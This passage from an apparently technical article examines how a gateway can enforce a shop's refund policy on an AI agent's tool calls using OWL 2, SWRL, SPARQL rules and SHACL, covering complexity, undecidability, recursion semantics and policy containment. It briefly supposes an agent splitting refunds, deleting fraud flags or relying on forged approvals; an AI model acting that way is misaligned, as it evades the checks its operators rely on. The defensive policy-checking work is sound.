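The effect of a missing axiom depends on whether the axioms identify requests to allow or requests to block. Suppose the personnel department introduces a limit of 750 euros and nobody adds an axiom for it. With the version above, the gateway refuses requests from managers with that limit because they are never labelled WithinLimit. If the shop had instead written axioms for a class OverLimit and blocked its members, the same omission would let a manager with that limit approve a refund of 5,000 euros.

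### What reasoning in OWL 2 costs

Even with OWL 2's restrictions in place, checking whether an ontology is consistent is N2EXPTIME-complete in combined complexity. In the worst case, the number of steps can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of size n, even on an idealized machine that always guesses right when it has to choose. This is about four billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

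Much of the complexity comes from combining features that are harmless separately. *The Complexity of Reasoning with Cardinality Restrictions and Nominals* (2011) proves this for a smaller logic. If a language allows counting and reading properties backwards, adding classes such as {ben} raises the complexity of a consistency check from EXPTIME to NEXPTIME. Such classes also destroy the tree model property, as the axiom with Ben at the end of both branches illustrates. Property chains add another exponential in OWL 2.

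Reasoning over most real ontologies takes far less computation than these bounds allow. But a gateway needs an answer within about a second, and the standard includes three profiles, sublanguages with much lower worst-case complexity. The table gives the complexity of a consistency check and shows which of the axioms for R1, R2 and R5 each profile accepts.

| Profile | Combined complexity | Data complexity | Accepts | Gives up, among other things |
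|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete | R2 | "or", "every value", counting, properties read backwards |
| QL | NLOGSPACE-complete | AC⁰ | R2 | "or", "every value", counting, property chains, classes such as {ben} |
| RL | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete | R1, R5 | "has some" and "or" in conclusions, limits above one |

EL suits very large vocabularies, such as those in medicine. QL suits large databases because a program can rewrite a question about the ontology as an ordinary database query. Answering that query is in AC⁰, a class of problems even easier than those in NLOGSPACE. RL suits rule engines. No profile accepts all three axioms, and none supports the comparison with 200, so a shop that chooses a profile has to let the gateway identify large refunds.

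RL is probably the best fit for a permission check. It allows the axioms that name each manager for R3. It doesn't allow the axiom for R2, but the shop loses little, because that axiom led the reasoner to infer an approver that nobody had recorded.

### R3 and R4 as rules

Rules have the variables that class descriptions lack. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), a proposal from 2004 that W3C published but never made a standard, adds if-then rules to OWL. R3 and R4 then take a line or two each:

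```
requestedBy(?r, ?e) ∧ hasLineManager(?e, ?m)
    ∧ approvedBy(?r, ?m) → LineApproved(?r)

approvedBy(?r, ?m) ∧ amount(?r, ?a) ∧ limit(?m, ?l)
    ∧ lessThanOrEqual(?a, ?l) → WithinLimit(?r)
```

The rule for R3 uses the variable ?m for both the line manager and the approver, so the two must be the same person. The rule for R4 uses lessThanOrEqual, a built-in SWRL function, to compare two values from different records.

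Together, the two rules can accept a request that nobody had the right to approve alone. Suppose Ben, Ana's line manager, has a limit of 300 euros, Carla has a limit of 5,000, and both approve the refund of 350. The request is LineApproved because of Ben and WithinLimit because of Carla. The shop should put both conditions in one rule with a single ?m, so that the same person has to meet both. The OWL axioms that list the cases have the same problem, and fixing it there would take an axiom for every combination of manager and limit.

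SWRL is monotonic, like OWL, so it cannot express a rule like "blocked because nobody has approved". The rules can only derive permissions, and the gateway has to refuse every request for which they derive no permission.

### Why OWL with unrestricted rules is undecidable

Logicians prove this with a puzzle about square tiles that have colored edges and come in a finite number of designs. The puzzle is to decide whether copies of the tiles can cover an infinite floor, without being rotated, so that touching edges always have the same color. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no procedure answers this question correctly for every set of designs.

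OWL can express most of the puzzle. The axioms state that every square of the floor has a square to its right and a square above it, that each square has exactly one design, and that the designs of neighbors match. These axioms do not yet describe a floor, however. Going right and then up may lead to a different square than going up and then right, so the squares can branch out as a tree and never meet. A single rule joins them:

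```
right(?x, ?y) ∧ up(?y, ?z) ∧ up(?x, ?u) ∧ right(?u, ?v)
    → sameAs(?z, ?v)
```

With this rule, the ontology is consistent exactly when the tiles can cover the floor. A reasoner that could always determine consistency could therefore solve the tile puzzle for every set of tiles, which Berger proved no algorithm can do.

The proof depends on axioms that keep supplying new individuals and a rule that closes loops among them. Most policies contain nothing like the infinite structure these create, and a reasoner may handle them without trouble. But no reasoner can guarantee an answer for every combination of ontology and rules, so a policy's author can't rely on the language alone to ensure that every check ends.

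### Rules for named individuals only

DL-safe rules are one way to regain decidability. A DL-safe rule looks like any other, but its variables can stand only for individuals named in the data. In the tile puzzle, the squares supplied by the axioms have no names, so the rule never applies to them and the floor never forms. There are also only finitely many ways to fill in the variables. The rule for R3 has three variables, so if the graph for Ana's request contains 50 names, there are at most 125,000 cases, and each is a plain statement about known individuals.

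The restriction changes what happens to R2. Suppose nobody has approved request17, the ontology contains the axiom that every large refund has a manager as approver, and the shop adds this rule:

`approvedBy(?r, ?m) ∧ Manager(?m) → Cleared(?r)`

Under unrestricted SWRL, the reasoner clears the request because the rule also applies to the unnamed manager whose existence the axiom implies. Under the DL-safe reading, the unnamed approver doesn't count, so the reasoner doesn't clear the request, which is clearly the better result for a permission check. But the shop gets this result only if it writes the condition as a rule. If it writes the same condition as an OWL axiom, `∃approvedBy.Manager ⊑ Cleared`, the unnamed approver counts again.

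Even a DL-safe rule does not require the approver to be known. Suppose the ontology also lists Ben and Carla as the only managers. Then in every possible state of the world, one of them has approved request17. Both have names, so the rule applies in either case, and the reasoner clears a request that nobody approved. This is another reason to keep the axiom for R2 out of the ontology.

Ignoring unnamed individuals is dangerous for prohibitions. Suppose the ontology states that every customer flagged for fraud has an open case, and a DL-safe rule blocks refunds to anyone with an open case. If the fraud department's system exports the flag without the case number, the case has no name, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent issues the refund. The shop should instead use the axiom `∃hasCase.OpenCase ⊑ Blocked`, which also covers unnamed cases.

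This rule translates into an axiom because its condition is a tree, with the customer at the root and the case on a branch. Logicians call rules of this kind description logic rules. Some translations take a trick. Suppose only large refunds need approval from the line manager. A chain can't normally test the class of its starting point, but one can invent a property isLarge that links every large refund to itself, using Self, and put it at the start of the chain:

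`isLarge ∘ requestedBy ∘ hasLineManager ⊑ needsApprovalFrom`

Nominal schemas cover loops such as R3. They are class descriptions with a variable in braces, and the variable ranges over named individuals:

`∃approvedBy.{x} ⊓ ∃requestedBy.∃hasLineManager.{x} ⊑ LineApproved`

This is shorthand for the list of axioms, one per manager. Only x needs a name, so unlike the DL-safe version, the rule works even if the requester has none. Adding nominal schemas to OWL 2 does not raise its worst-case complexity, but the list gets long with several variables (three variables and 40 names give 64,000 axioms). W3C has not adopted nominal schemas.

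### Negation and the order of rules

W3C's own rule language, SPARQL 1.2 RL, works directly on the triples in a graph. R3 and R4 together look like this:

```
RULE { ?r :status :approved } WHERE GROUND {
  ?r :requestedBy ?e .  ?e :hasLineManager ?m .
  ?r :approvedBy ?m ;  :amount ?a .
  ?m :limit ?l .  FILTER ( ?a <= ?l ) }
```

The optional word GROUND restricts the rule to triples that the engine received as input, so the rule cannot rely on another rule to derive Ben's approval. R3 and R4 still work under this restriction because they need only recorded facts. A rule for R2 might fail if the data list Ben as a team lead and another rule has to derive that he is a manager.

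Unlike SWRL, the language has negation as failure. Completing the rules layer by layer is impossible, however, if rules that test for an absence depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the sales department and the fraud team each contribute a rule:

```
RULE { ?c :status :trusted } WHERE {
  ?c a :Customer .  NOT { ?c :status :flagged } }

RULE { ?c :status :flagged } WHERE {
  ?c :sharesAddressWith ?d .  NOT { ?d :status :trusted } }
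```

Two customers share an address, and nobody has flagged either of them. If the engine ran the sales rule first, both would be trusted and the fraud team's rule would flag neither. If it ran the fraud team's rule first, neither customer would be trusted yet, so the rule would flag both. Whether the agent pays would depend only on which rule ran first.

W3C excludes such cases with the stratification condition. An engine builds a graph of the rules, with an arrow from one rule to another if the second can produce triples that the first looks for. An arrow is closed if the first rule must wait for the second to finish, for example when it looks for the triple inside a NOT. Otherwise, the arrow is open. The condition forbids any cycle that contains a closed arrow. A rule may still depend on itself through open arrows, which lets rules trace exposure to a security flaw along a chain of any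 length.

If a set of rules violates the condition, the draft defines no outcome. The draft's sample algorithm reports an error, but engines don't have to use that algorithm. The shop should therefore test how its engine reacts and treat an error as a refusal. It can run this test before the policy goes live, because the condition depends only on the rules, not on the data. The test has to cover the combined policy, since the sales rule and the fraud team's rule each satisfy the condition separately.

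Writing NOT GROUND in the sales rule would remove the circular dependency, because the rule would then check only the original data for flags. It would also change the policy, since a customer could be both trusted and flagged by a rule.

Only that language has this protection. W3C now lists SHACL 1.2 Inference Rules as SHACL's framework for rules. In it, rule writers assign rules to layers by hand and are responsible for making the order predictable.

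Rule sets can also import other rule sets from the web. An imported file can contain triples as well as rules, including a triple that records an approval by Ben. GROUND keeps such triples out of the rule for R3 and R4, but it doesn't stop an imported rule from marking request17 as approved. Andy Seaborne, one of the draft's editors, called imports from the web risky in the August minutes of W3C's *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026). The November draft makes imports optional and allows an engine to accept only certain rule sets, or only a verified copy, and a gateway has little reason to accept any others.

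### When rules create new values

Rules can calculate, and this raises the question of whether they always stop. Suppose a manager who goes on holiday can delegate approvals to a colleague, with a limit 100 euros lower:

```
RULE { ?d :limit ?new } WHERE {
  ?m :delegatesTo ?d .  ?m :limit ?old .
  SET ( ?new := ?old - 100 ) }
```

Suppose a rule gives each delegate a limit 100 euros below the delegator's. Ben has a limit of 500 euros and delegates to Carla, so Carla gets 400. If Carla has also delegated to Ben, he gets a second limit of 300, she gets a second limit of 200, and the limits keep falling, even below zero. Each step produces a new triple, so the rule engine never finishes.

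W3C's February draft allowed such infinite loops because its stratification condition covered only negation and left calculations unrestricted. The working group knew of the problem. In January, Livio Robaldo (2026) argued in *Allowing SHACL rules to create new RDF resources* that the language could not eliminate infinite loops entirely and should not try. Whoever writes the rules should be able to show that they terminate, as programmers do for loops in Java or Python. This is easy in the holiday example, because the numbers stop at 100 if a filter lets the rule lower only limits above 100.

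No tool can make this check for every set of rules. *Foundations of Declarative Data Analysis Using Limit Datalog Programs* (Kaminski, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2017) considers rules with whole numbers and no negation, and proves that it is undecidable whether such rules derive a given fact, even if addition is the only operation and each statement contains at most one number. The proof encodes the run of an arbitrary computer program by combining each moment and memory position into a single number. A triple can hold one number, as its object, so the result appears to apply to the February draft too. A shop using that version could have written a policy for which no procedure could determine whether a refund was permitted.

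W3C chose a stricter solution than Robaldo's. By May, it had turned rules that calculate a value into run-once rules, which the engine applies once, after every rule that could supply their input. A run-once rule has only closed arrows, so one that uses its own output as input violates the stratification condition. The introduction to the May draft still made users responsible for avoiding infinite loops, but the July draft omitted that sentence.

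Evaluation always ends for rules that meet the condition. Each run-once rule adds finitely many new values, and the remaining rules only recombine existing values, so the rules eventually run out of new triples to add. Evaluation may still take a long time, and W3C advises applications to limit the computation and memory a rule set can use.

Rules that count or sum, including one for the daily total in R6, are also run-once rules. The total is missing on the day's first request only if the rule groups refunds by a key, such as the customer. If the rule sums the whole day's refunds without a key, the procedure in the November draft creates a group even when there are no refunds, so the total is zero and R6 needs no default value.

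The stricter solution also rejects harmless rules. The holiday rule violates the condition even if it includes the filter and no two managers ever delegate to each other, because W3C's test takes neither into account. The shop can write a separate rule for each handover, with properties such as limitAfterOne and limitAfterTwo, but then it has to set the maximum number of handovers in advance.

Kaminski and colleagues offer a less restrictive approach. In their limit Datalog, a rule that calculates a number keeps only the largest or the smallest value for each individual. If only the largest limit counts, Ben's 500 makes the later 300 irrelevant, and the loop between Ben and Carla ends after one round. They proved that reasoning with such rules is decidable if multiplication is restricted, and that it takes polynomial time in the size of the data under a further condition called stability.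 W3C's language can also select a maximum, but only in a rule that runs once, so it cannot do so at every step of a chain of delegations.

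## What SHACL can check and what can be proved about it

Class descriptions in OWL could not express R3 because they branch like trees and cannot refer back to a person already mentioned. SHACL avoids this problem because a shape can follow two routes through the graph and compare where they end. This shape combines R2 and R3:

```
:ApprovalShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:or (
        [ sh:path :amount ; sh:maxInclusive 200 ]
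        [ sh:path ( :requestedBy :hasLineManager ) ;
          sh:minCount 1 ;
          sh:equals :approvedBy ] ) .
```

A request for at most 200 euros needs no approval. For a larger request, `sh:path` leads from the request to the requester and then to the line manager, and `sh:equals` requires the people found there to be exactly the people listed under approvedBy. For request17, both sets contain only Ben, so it passes. If Carla had approved it instead, the sets would differ and the validator would report a violation.

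`sh:equals` compares sets, which has odd effects when a set is empty or has several members. If Ana has no line manager on record and nobody has approved, both sets are empty and therefore equal, so the shape also needs `sh:minCount 1`. If Ana reports to two managers, `sh:equals` requires both to approve.

Two other comparisons are looser. In the August 2026 draft of SHACL 1.2 Core, W3C includes `sh:subsetOf`, which requires every approver to be one of the line managers. `sh:disjoint` requires two sets to have no member in common, so negating it requires at least one shared member. Pareti, Konstantinidis and Mogavero (2021), in *Satisfiability and Containment of Recursive SHACL*, use this negation in an example where students must share a faculty with their supervisor. Without `sh:minCount`, the three versions treat a refund of 350 euros as follows:

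| Situation | `sh:equals` | `sh:subsetOf` | Negated `sh:disjoint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben approves | passes | passes | passes |
| Ben and Carla both approve | fails | fails | passes |
| Ana has two line managers and one approves | fails | passes | passes |
| Nobody approves | fails | passes | fails |
| Nobody approves and Ana has no line manager on record | passes | passes | fails |

The last column suits a permission check best, because it never passes a large refund that nobody approved.

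R4 compares two numbers from different records. One way to write it is to start from the approver, who has the limit, and go back to the request for the amount:

```
:LimitShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetObjectsOf :approvedBy ;
    sh:property [ sh:path :limit ; sh:minCount 1 ] ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ( [ sh:inversePath :approvedBy ] :amount ) ;
        sh:lessThanOrEquals :limit ] .
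```

The shape targets anyone listed as an approver, so the validator tests Ben. The path follows approvedBy backwards from Ben to request17, and then to its amount, 350. Under W3C's definition, the validator compares every amount it finds with every limit, and reports a violation if the amount is larger or if the two values cannot be compared. Ben passes if his limit is 500. If somebody entered his limit as the text "500 euros", he fails, which is the safe outcome. If he has no limit, the validator has nothing to compare and reports no violation, so the shape separately requires a limit.

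The backward step also reaches every other request in the graph that Ben approved, and the gateway has to load the day's earlier refunds for R6. Suppose Ben approved 700 euros in the morning and his limit fell to 500 at noon. The morning's refund now violates the shape and blocks Ana's request. The August draft accepts a path on both sides of the comparison, so the shape can start from the current request instead:

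`[ sh:path :amount ; sh:lessThanOrEquals ( :approvedBy :limit ) ]`

This version still needs a separate condition that every approver has a limit. It compares the amount with every approver's limit, so it rejects the refund that the two SWRL rules cleared, where only Carla's limit was high enough. But if a colleague with a limit of 100 adds an approval to a request that Ben was allowed to approve alone, the shape rejects that request too.

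The August draft can also check where a statement came from. A reifier is a node that stands for a triple and holds facts about it, such as which system recorded it. A shape can require every approvedBy triple to have a reifier, and every one of those reifiers to name the approval system as the source. An approval that the agent found in a customer's email would then fail validation. The gateway must write these reifiers itself, because an agent that can add an approval to the graph could also add a false source.

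For R5, the draft has `sh:uniqueValuesFor`, which can require that no two refunds in the graph are for the same order. If the gateway also describes the proposed payment in the graph as a refund, the validator detects the duplicate before any money is sent. Another property, `sh:agentInstruction`, holds plain-language instructions for a software agent. Validators ignore it, so a rule written only there is no more binding than an instruction in the prompt.

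### Adding up the day's refunds

R6 limits refunds to 1,000 euros a day. SHACL Core can count values and compare them, but it has no constraint that adds them up. The extensions in W3C's *SHACL 1.2 SPARQL Extensions* (2026) fill this gap by letting a shape contain a query. Without the prefix declarations, R6 could look like this:

```
:DailyTotalShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetNode :currentCall ;
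    sh:sparql [ sh:select """
        SELECT $this WHERE {
            $this :day ?d .
            ?r :day ?d ; :amount ?a .
        }
        GROUP BY $this
        HAVING ( SUM(?a) > 1000 ) """ ] .
```

The validator reports a violation for each row the query returns. `$this` stands for the current call, and `?r` covers every refund from the same day, including the proposed one. If the shop has already paid 700 euros, the total is 1,050, the query returns a row, and the gateway refuses the refund. If it has paid 600, the total is 950 and the query returns nothing.

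Anything that prevents the query from returning a row therefore lets the payment through. If the gateway does not record the day of the current call, the pattern has no match and the call conforms. The same happens if one of the day's refunds has the amount "80 euros" as text. SPARQL cannot add text to numbers, so the sum is an error, the HAVING condition is not met, and the query returns nothing. One badly formatted record would disable R6 for the rest of the day. The shop can prevent this with a Core shape that requires every refund to have a day and a decimal amount.

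Alternatively, the gateway or a rule can calculate the total first and attach it to the call as a triple, so that `sh:maxInclusive 1000` is enough. This is simpler to validate, but if the gateway does the sum, part of R6 moves from the policy into program code.

### Which version a shop can rely on

SHACL 1.2 Core was still a working draft on 28 August 2026, and W3C warned that it could change or replace the text at any time. The working group had planned to apply in January for Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites implementers to try a specification. In March its co-chairs, Car and Papoutsoglou, told another W3C group that the text was close to final and asked for comments. The May minutes in W3C's *Data Shapes WG* (2026) record minimal feedback on Core and the SPARQL extensions.

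Comparing a path with a single property is the conservative choice. Pareti and colleagues used it with the 2017 version of SHACL, so a shop can write R3 with `sh:equals` or a negated `sh:disjoint`, and R4 from the approver's side. The forms with `sh:subsetOf`, reifiers, `sh:uniqueValuesFor` or a path on both sides depend on the draft, and a validator built for the 2017 version may not recognize them. The shop should test its validator with requests that ought to fail, because a validator that skips a constraint it does not recognize reports no violation.

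### Checking a request and checking the policy

Validating the graph for a single request takes little computation. If no shape refers back to itself, validation is P-complete in combined complexity, so it takes time polynomial in the combined size of the policy and the data. In data complexity, where the policy is fixed, it is NLogSpace-complete. A program then needs to store little more than a few positions in the graph, for example when it follows a chain of line managers.

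But a team responsible for the agent's safety also needs to find mistakes in the policy itself, such as rules that contradict each other. Suppose the fraud team adds a shape requiring the approver of a large refund to work outside the requester's department, while the personnel department's shapes require line managers to work in the same department as their staff. Together with R3, these shapes make it impossible to approve any large refund. The validator does not report this conflict. It rejects each request with a plausible reason, and it could take weeks for somebody to notice that no large refund ever passes.

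A satisfiability check can find this conflict if the team checks whether a large refund could ever conform to RefundShape. Checking only whether the policy as a whole is satisfiable would miss it, because an order lookup still passes. Pareti and colleagues note that an unsatisfiable shape need not make a whole set of shapes unsatisfiable, but that it probably indicates a design error.

The team also needs to know whether a revised policy permits more than the old one. Suppose Ana gets a second line manager and a developer replaces `sh:equals` with `sh:subsetOf` so that one approval is enough. As the table shows, a large refund with no approver now passes. Replaying last year's requests would miss the mistake if every large refund had an approver. A containment check would find a request that conforms to the new policy but not to the old one, such as a request for 350 euros with no approver.

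If each policy is contained in the other, the two are equivalent, so checking containment both ways can confirm that simplifying the shapes or rewriting them for speed has not changed the policy. A containment procedure can also test satisfiability, because a policy is unsatisfiable exactly when it is contained in one that no graph can meet.

### Where these questions become undecidable

Pareti and colleagues translated SHACL into first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", extended with counting and with chains of any length. They studied how combinations of eight prominent SHACL features affect satisfiability and containment. Both problems are EXPTIME-complete for the base language and undecidable for full SHACL.

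The tile puzzle from the previous section shows how this can happen. SHACL can describe its floor with features that all have a use in the refund policy:

```
:SquareShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetNode :start ;
    sh:targetObjectsOf :right , :up ;
    sh:property [ sh:path :right ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path :up ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ( :right :up ) ; sh:equals :diagonal ] ;
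    sh:property [ sh:path ( :up :right ) ; sh:equals :diagonal ] .
```

The last two constraints ensure that going right then up leads to the same diagonal neighbor as going up then right, as the SWRL rule did in the earlier proof. A few more constraints describe the tile designs. Some graph, possibly an infinite one, then satisfies the shapes exactly when the tiles can cover the floor, so satisfiability is undecidable.

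The refund policy uses the same features, since R3 requires comparing paths and R5 requires counting. As with SWRL, no tool can always give an answer, but the refund policy itself may still be easy to analyze.

Data graphs are finite, and Pareti and colleagues point out that finite satisfiability is usually what matters in practice. Some constraints can be satisfied only by an infinite graph. For example, if every employee must have a line manager and nobody may be their own superior, directly or indirectly, only an infinite staff could satisfy the policy. A proof of containment over all graphs, including infinite ones, also holds for finite graphs, but a counterexample may be a false alarm if it exists only as an infinite graph. Satisfiability of the tile shapes is still undecidable over finite graphs, because the question becomes whether the tiles can cover the floor in a repeating pattern,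 which is also undecidable.

A team can still search for mistakes by having a program generate small graphs and validate each against both versions of the policy. A graph that passes the new version but fails the old is a counterexample. If a finite counterexample exists, a search through larger and larger graphs will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may never end, and the team learns only that there is no counterexample up to the size checked so far. For the change to `sh:subsetOf`, a graph with one request and no approver is a counterexample, so the program would find the mistake almost at once.

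The team has to simplify the policy to get a proof. It can replace the path comparison in R3 with one case for each manager, as in OWL. The gateway can mark which refunds are large and which amounts are within the approver's limit, so the shapes no longer compare numbers. The proof then covers the simplified shapes, but not the code that applies the marks.

### Shapes that refer to themselves

Suppose managers can delegate approvals, and delegates can delegate further. A natural definition of an approver refers to itself:

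```
:ApproverShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:or (
        [ sh:class :Manager ]
        [ sh:path :delegatedBy ;
          sh:qualifiedValueShape :ApproverShape ;
          sh:qualifiedMinCount 1 ] ) .
```

The rule that an approver is either a manager or somebody to whom an approver has delegated can be written as a recursive shape, meaning one that refers to itself. W3C permits recursive shapes but doesn't define what they mean. It says that some validators translate shapes into a fixed set of SPARQL queries and would have to handle cycles if the standard required recursion, while others already support recursion in their own ways. W3C expects later work, for example in its community groups, to define dialects in which recursion has a fixed meaning. Until then, a validator may reject recursive shapes, or accept them and report a failure only when it meets a loop in the data.

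Such a loop arises if Ben is no longer a manager, Carla never was one, and each has delegated to the other. Each is then an approver if the other is, so there are two consistent answers: both are approvers, or neither is.

Logicians have proposed several semantics for recursive SHACL, which give different results for this graph. Under supported-model semantics, the validator looks for an assignment that labels every node as meeting or not meeting each shape and agrees with all the definitions. Brave validation requires only one suitable assignment. The assignment in which Ben and Carla are both approvers agrees with the definition, so either can approve a refund based on the other's delegation. Cautious validation requires every assignment that agrees with the definitions to make Ben an approver. Not all of them do, so he fails.

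The stable-model semantics rules out labels that support only each other, so it leaves just the assignment in which neither Ben nor Carla is an approver. The well-founded semantics reaches the same result step by step. It starts with no labels. In each round, it adds the labels that certainly follow from the data, then finds the largest set of labels that nothing outside the set could support and marks them as false. It stops when nothing changes. Ben's and Carla's labels depend only on each other, so both become false in the first round. If Ben were still a manager, the first round would make him an approver and the second would add Carla.

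The semantics can also differ when recursive shapes use negation. The sales department and the fraud team could write their circular rules as shapes: a customer is trusted unless flagged, and flagged if somebody at the same address is not trusted. If two customers share an address, these rules allow both to be trusted or both to be flagged. *Static Analysis of Recursive SHACL* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2026) gives a similar example with two nodes, which has two supported models, while the well-founded semantics leaves every label undefined.

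| Semantics | Is Ben an approver? | Is the customer trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, brave | yes | yes |
| Stable, brave | no | yes |
| Well-founded | no | undefined, so the check fails |

Under either brave semantics, the same customer would also pass a check that requires them to be flagged, because the validator may use a different assignment for each check. The well-founded semantics is the safest of the three for permissions because it accepts a request only if the acceptance can be derived step by step from the data, and refuses it when the definitions don't determine an answer.

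The choice of semantics also affects how long validation can take. Under supported-model semantics, validation with recursive shapes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from definitions such as "a node is red if it is red", which allow a node to count as either red or not red. With three such colors and a shape that requires neighboring nodes to differ, validating a graph means deciding whether it can be colored with three colors, a standard NP-complete problem. This example contains no circular negation. According to Oudshoorn and colleagues, Corman, Reutter and Savković had already found in 2018 that validation can be intractable even when shapes negate only shapes from an earlier layer.

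Pareti and colleagues proved that four variants, with brave or cautious validation and with or without undefined labels, are equivalent if no shape is recursive. The shop can often avoid recursion. It can express the delegation rule as a path that follows delegatedBy any number of times and must end at a manager, and W3C does define what such a path means. Ben and Carla would both fail because their loop contains no manager. The path is not enough if each person along the chain must also meet a condition, such as not being suspended.

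### Comparing recursive policies

Oudshoorn and colleagues studied containment for recursive shapes in a small language. The language has "and", "or", "not", "some value" and "every value", and its shapes can follow properties in both directions and refer to named individuals. It has no counting, path comparison or number comparison. The undecidability result described earlier relied on counting and path equality, so one might expect containment to be decidable in this language.

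It is undecidable under the supported and stable semantics. The proof uses the tile puzzle again, with two sets of shapes. The first set describes the floor as before, except that it cannot require the two routes to the diagonal neighbor to end at the same square. The second set lets the validator label each square freely as A or B, and accepts a graph if right-then-up from some square leads to an A and up-then-right from that same square leads to a B.

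If the two routes lead to different squares anywhere, the validator can label one A and the other B, and the graph satisfies the second set. If the routes always meet, no labelling works, because one square would need both labels. A graph that satisfies the first set but not the second is therefore a properly tiled floor. Containment fails exactly when such a floor exists, so a procedure for deciding containment would also solve the tile puzzle.

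Containment has this power because labels can be chosen freely. A graph fails the second set only if no possible labelling satisfies it, which lets the shapes express a condition that the small language cannot state directly. Under supported-model semantics, definitions such as "a node is A if it is A" allow this choice, so the result holds even without circular negation. Under stable semantics, the proof needs circular negation, in which a node is A if it is not B, and B if it is not A.

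The well-founded semantics gives each graph exactly one set of labels, so this method of proof fails. Oudshoorn and colleagues proved that containment is then decidable in single exponential time, which is no harder than checking whether a single shape expression is satisfiable. They translate the shapes into the full hybrid μ-calculus, a logic that can express the repeated steps of the well-founded construction. This formula can be exponentially longer than the shapes when written out in full, so a standard procedure would take too long. Instead, they build an automaton directly from the shapes and use it to search for a tree-like counterexample.

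For shapes without recursion, the semantics give the same results, so the exponential bound applies whichever one the validator uses. A shop that avoids recursion can express R1 in the small language, R2 with the gateway's mark for large refunds, R3 with one case per manager, and R8 with classes for flagged and released customers. R5 still needs counting, and R6 needs a sum. Exponential time in the worst case is tolerable for a check that runs only when somebody changes the policy. The lack of tools is a greater obstacle. Oudshoorn and colleagues report that no static analysis service yet compares two sets of SHACL shapes.

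## Rules about what an action changes and what came before it

SHACL shapes and OWL axioms describe one state of the data at a time. If Ben approves a refund and the agent then pays it, the graph ends up with the same triples as if the agent had paid first and Ben had approved afterwards. A gateway that checks each call before it runs still enforces the correct order, because it blocks the payment if the approval is missing. But some rules depend on earlier actions or on the change itself, and a single state may not contain the information needed to check them.

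Suppose the agent splits a refund on order52 into two requests of 150 euros, made an hour apart. Each request is acceptable by itself, but together they violate R5. Whether the gateway detects the violation depends on what it puts into the graph.

### Three graphs a gateway can validate

The simplest graph contains the request and the current facts about it. The shop then has to write each rule as a condition on the current state. For R5, the condition is that the order has no refund yet. Every tool that can create a refund needs a shape with this condition. If the shop later adds a tool for partial refunds and forgets the condition, the second refund of 150 euros goes through.

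Alternatively, the gateway can validate the graph that the action would produce. It copies the current graph, adds the triples for the new refund and validates the copy. R5 can still be written as at most one refund per order, and one shape covers every tool. However, a single old violation, such as an order from last year with two refunds, makes every resulting graph invalid and so blocks every action. The gateway therefore has to validate the graph before and after the change, and refuse only calls that add a violation. The check also misses bad actions that produce valid graphs. If the agent deletes a customer's fraud flag, the resulting graph conforms to R8, and so does the graph after a refund to that customer.

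A log avoids this problem. The gateway stores each past action as a node with its time, order and amount, and validates the log together with the proposed action. The shop can then require that only the legal department deletes fraud flags. It can also guard against split refunds, for example by requiring a manager's approval once a customer's refunds exceed 200 euros in a day.

| Graph | Second refund on order52 | Agent deletes a fraud flag | Nobody notifies the customer (R7) |
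|---|---|---|---|
| Request and current facts | blocked if the tool's shape tests for earlier refunds | blocked if a shape covers the deletion tool | not detected |
| Graph after the action | blocked | allowed | not detected |
| Log of actions | blocked | blocked if a shape covers deletions | detected after 24 hours, when the money has gone |

A log only helps if it is complete, and refunds that staff pay by hand are easy to miss. Even a complete log may not be enough, because a busy shop may run several copies of its gateway, and two of them might handle the two refunds at the same moment. Each copy reads the log, finds no refund for order52 and allows the call. No shape can prevent this, because the graph each copy validates was correct when that copy read the log. The gateway has to process calls about the same order one at a time, or record the first refund as pending before any copy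 reads the log for the second. For R6 it has to do this across all orders, because they share one daily total.

### Turning the result into a condition on the present

*SHACL Validation under Graph Updates* (Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for turning a constraint on the graph after an update into the matching condition on the graph before it. The shop could then write R5 once, in its natural form, and use a program to work out what each tool has to test.

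The method needs a formal description of each action. In the update language of Ahmetaj and colleagues, a basic action adds nodes to a class or removes them from it, or adds or removes links between pairs of nodes. A shape selects the nodes and a path selects the pairs, so one action can change many places in the graph. Actions can form a sequence. A conditional action checks whether the graph conforms to some shapes, then does one thing if it does and another if it doesn't. Actions can contain variables, which work like the arguments of a tool call.

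Their introductory example is a hospital database. Every patient must have an address, and every address must have a city and a house number. For privacy reasons, the hospital writes an update that deletes the house numbers from all patients' addresses. The hospital can tell without looking at the patients' data that this update violates the constraint, because it leaves an address without a house number in any valid database with at least one patient. The hospital has to change either the update or the constraint, for example by requiring only a city.

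The method is called regression because it works backwards from the result. Wherever a constraint mentions a class or property that the action adds to, regression replaces the name with "the old members or the new ones". For a removal, it substitutes "the old members without the removed ones". If the agent pays refund2 on order52, R5 for that order changes as follows:

```
constraint on the graph after the payment:    ≤1 hasRefund
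condition on the graph before the payment:    ≤1 ( hasRefund ∪ {(order52, refund2)} )
```

The sign ∪ combines the existing links with the new one. Since refund2 counts as the one permitted refund, order52 must not already have another. The shop would otherwise have to write this condition by hand. Ahmetaj and colleagues proved that the graph after an action conforms to the original shapes exactly when the graph before it conforms to the rewritten ones.

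For a sequence, regression starts with the last action and ends with the first. If an agent submits a plan to pay both refund1 and refund2, the condition becomes:

`≤1 ( hasRefund ∪ {(order52, refund1)} ∪ {(order52, refund2)} )`

Order52 can't satisfy this, whatever the graph contains, so the gateway can refuse the plan before the first payment. A conditional action produces two rewritten versions, one for each branch, and the condition determines which one must hold.

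In a second hospital example, an action has an overlooked side effect. Ann and Ben treat patient p1, and Tom treats p2. Anyone who treats a patient must be a physician or treat an active patient. When p2 goes home, an action changes p2's status from active to discharged and removes physician status from anyone who treats only p2. Tom still has a treatment link to p2, but he is no longer a physician and treats no active patient, so the graph is invalid. Adding an action that deletes all treatment links to p2 makes the graph valid again.

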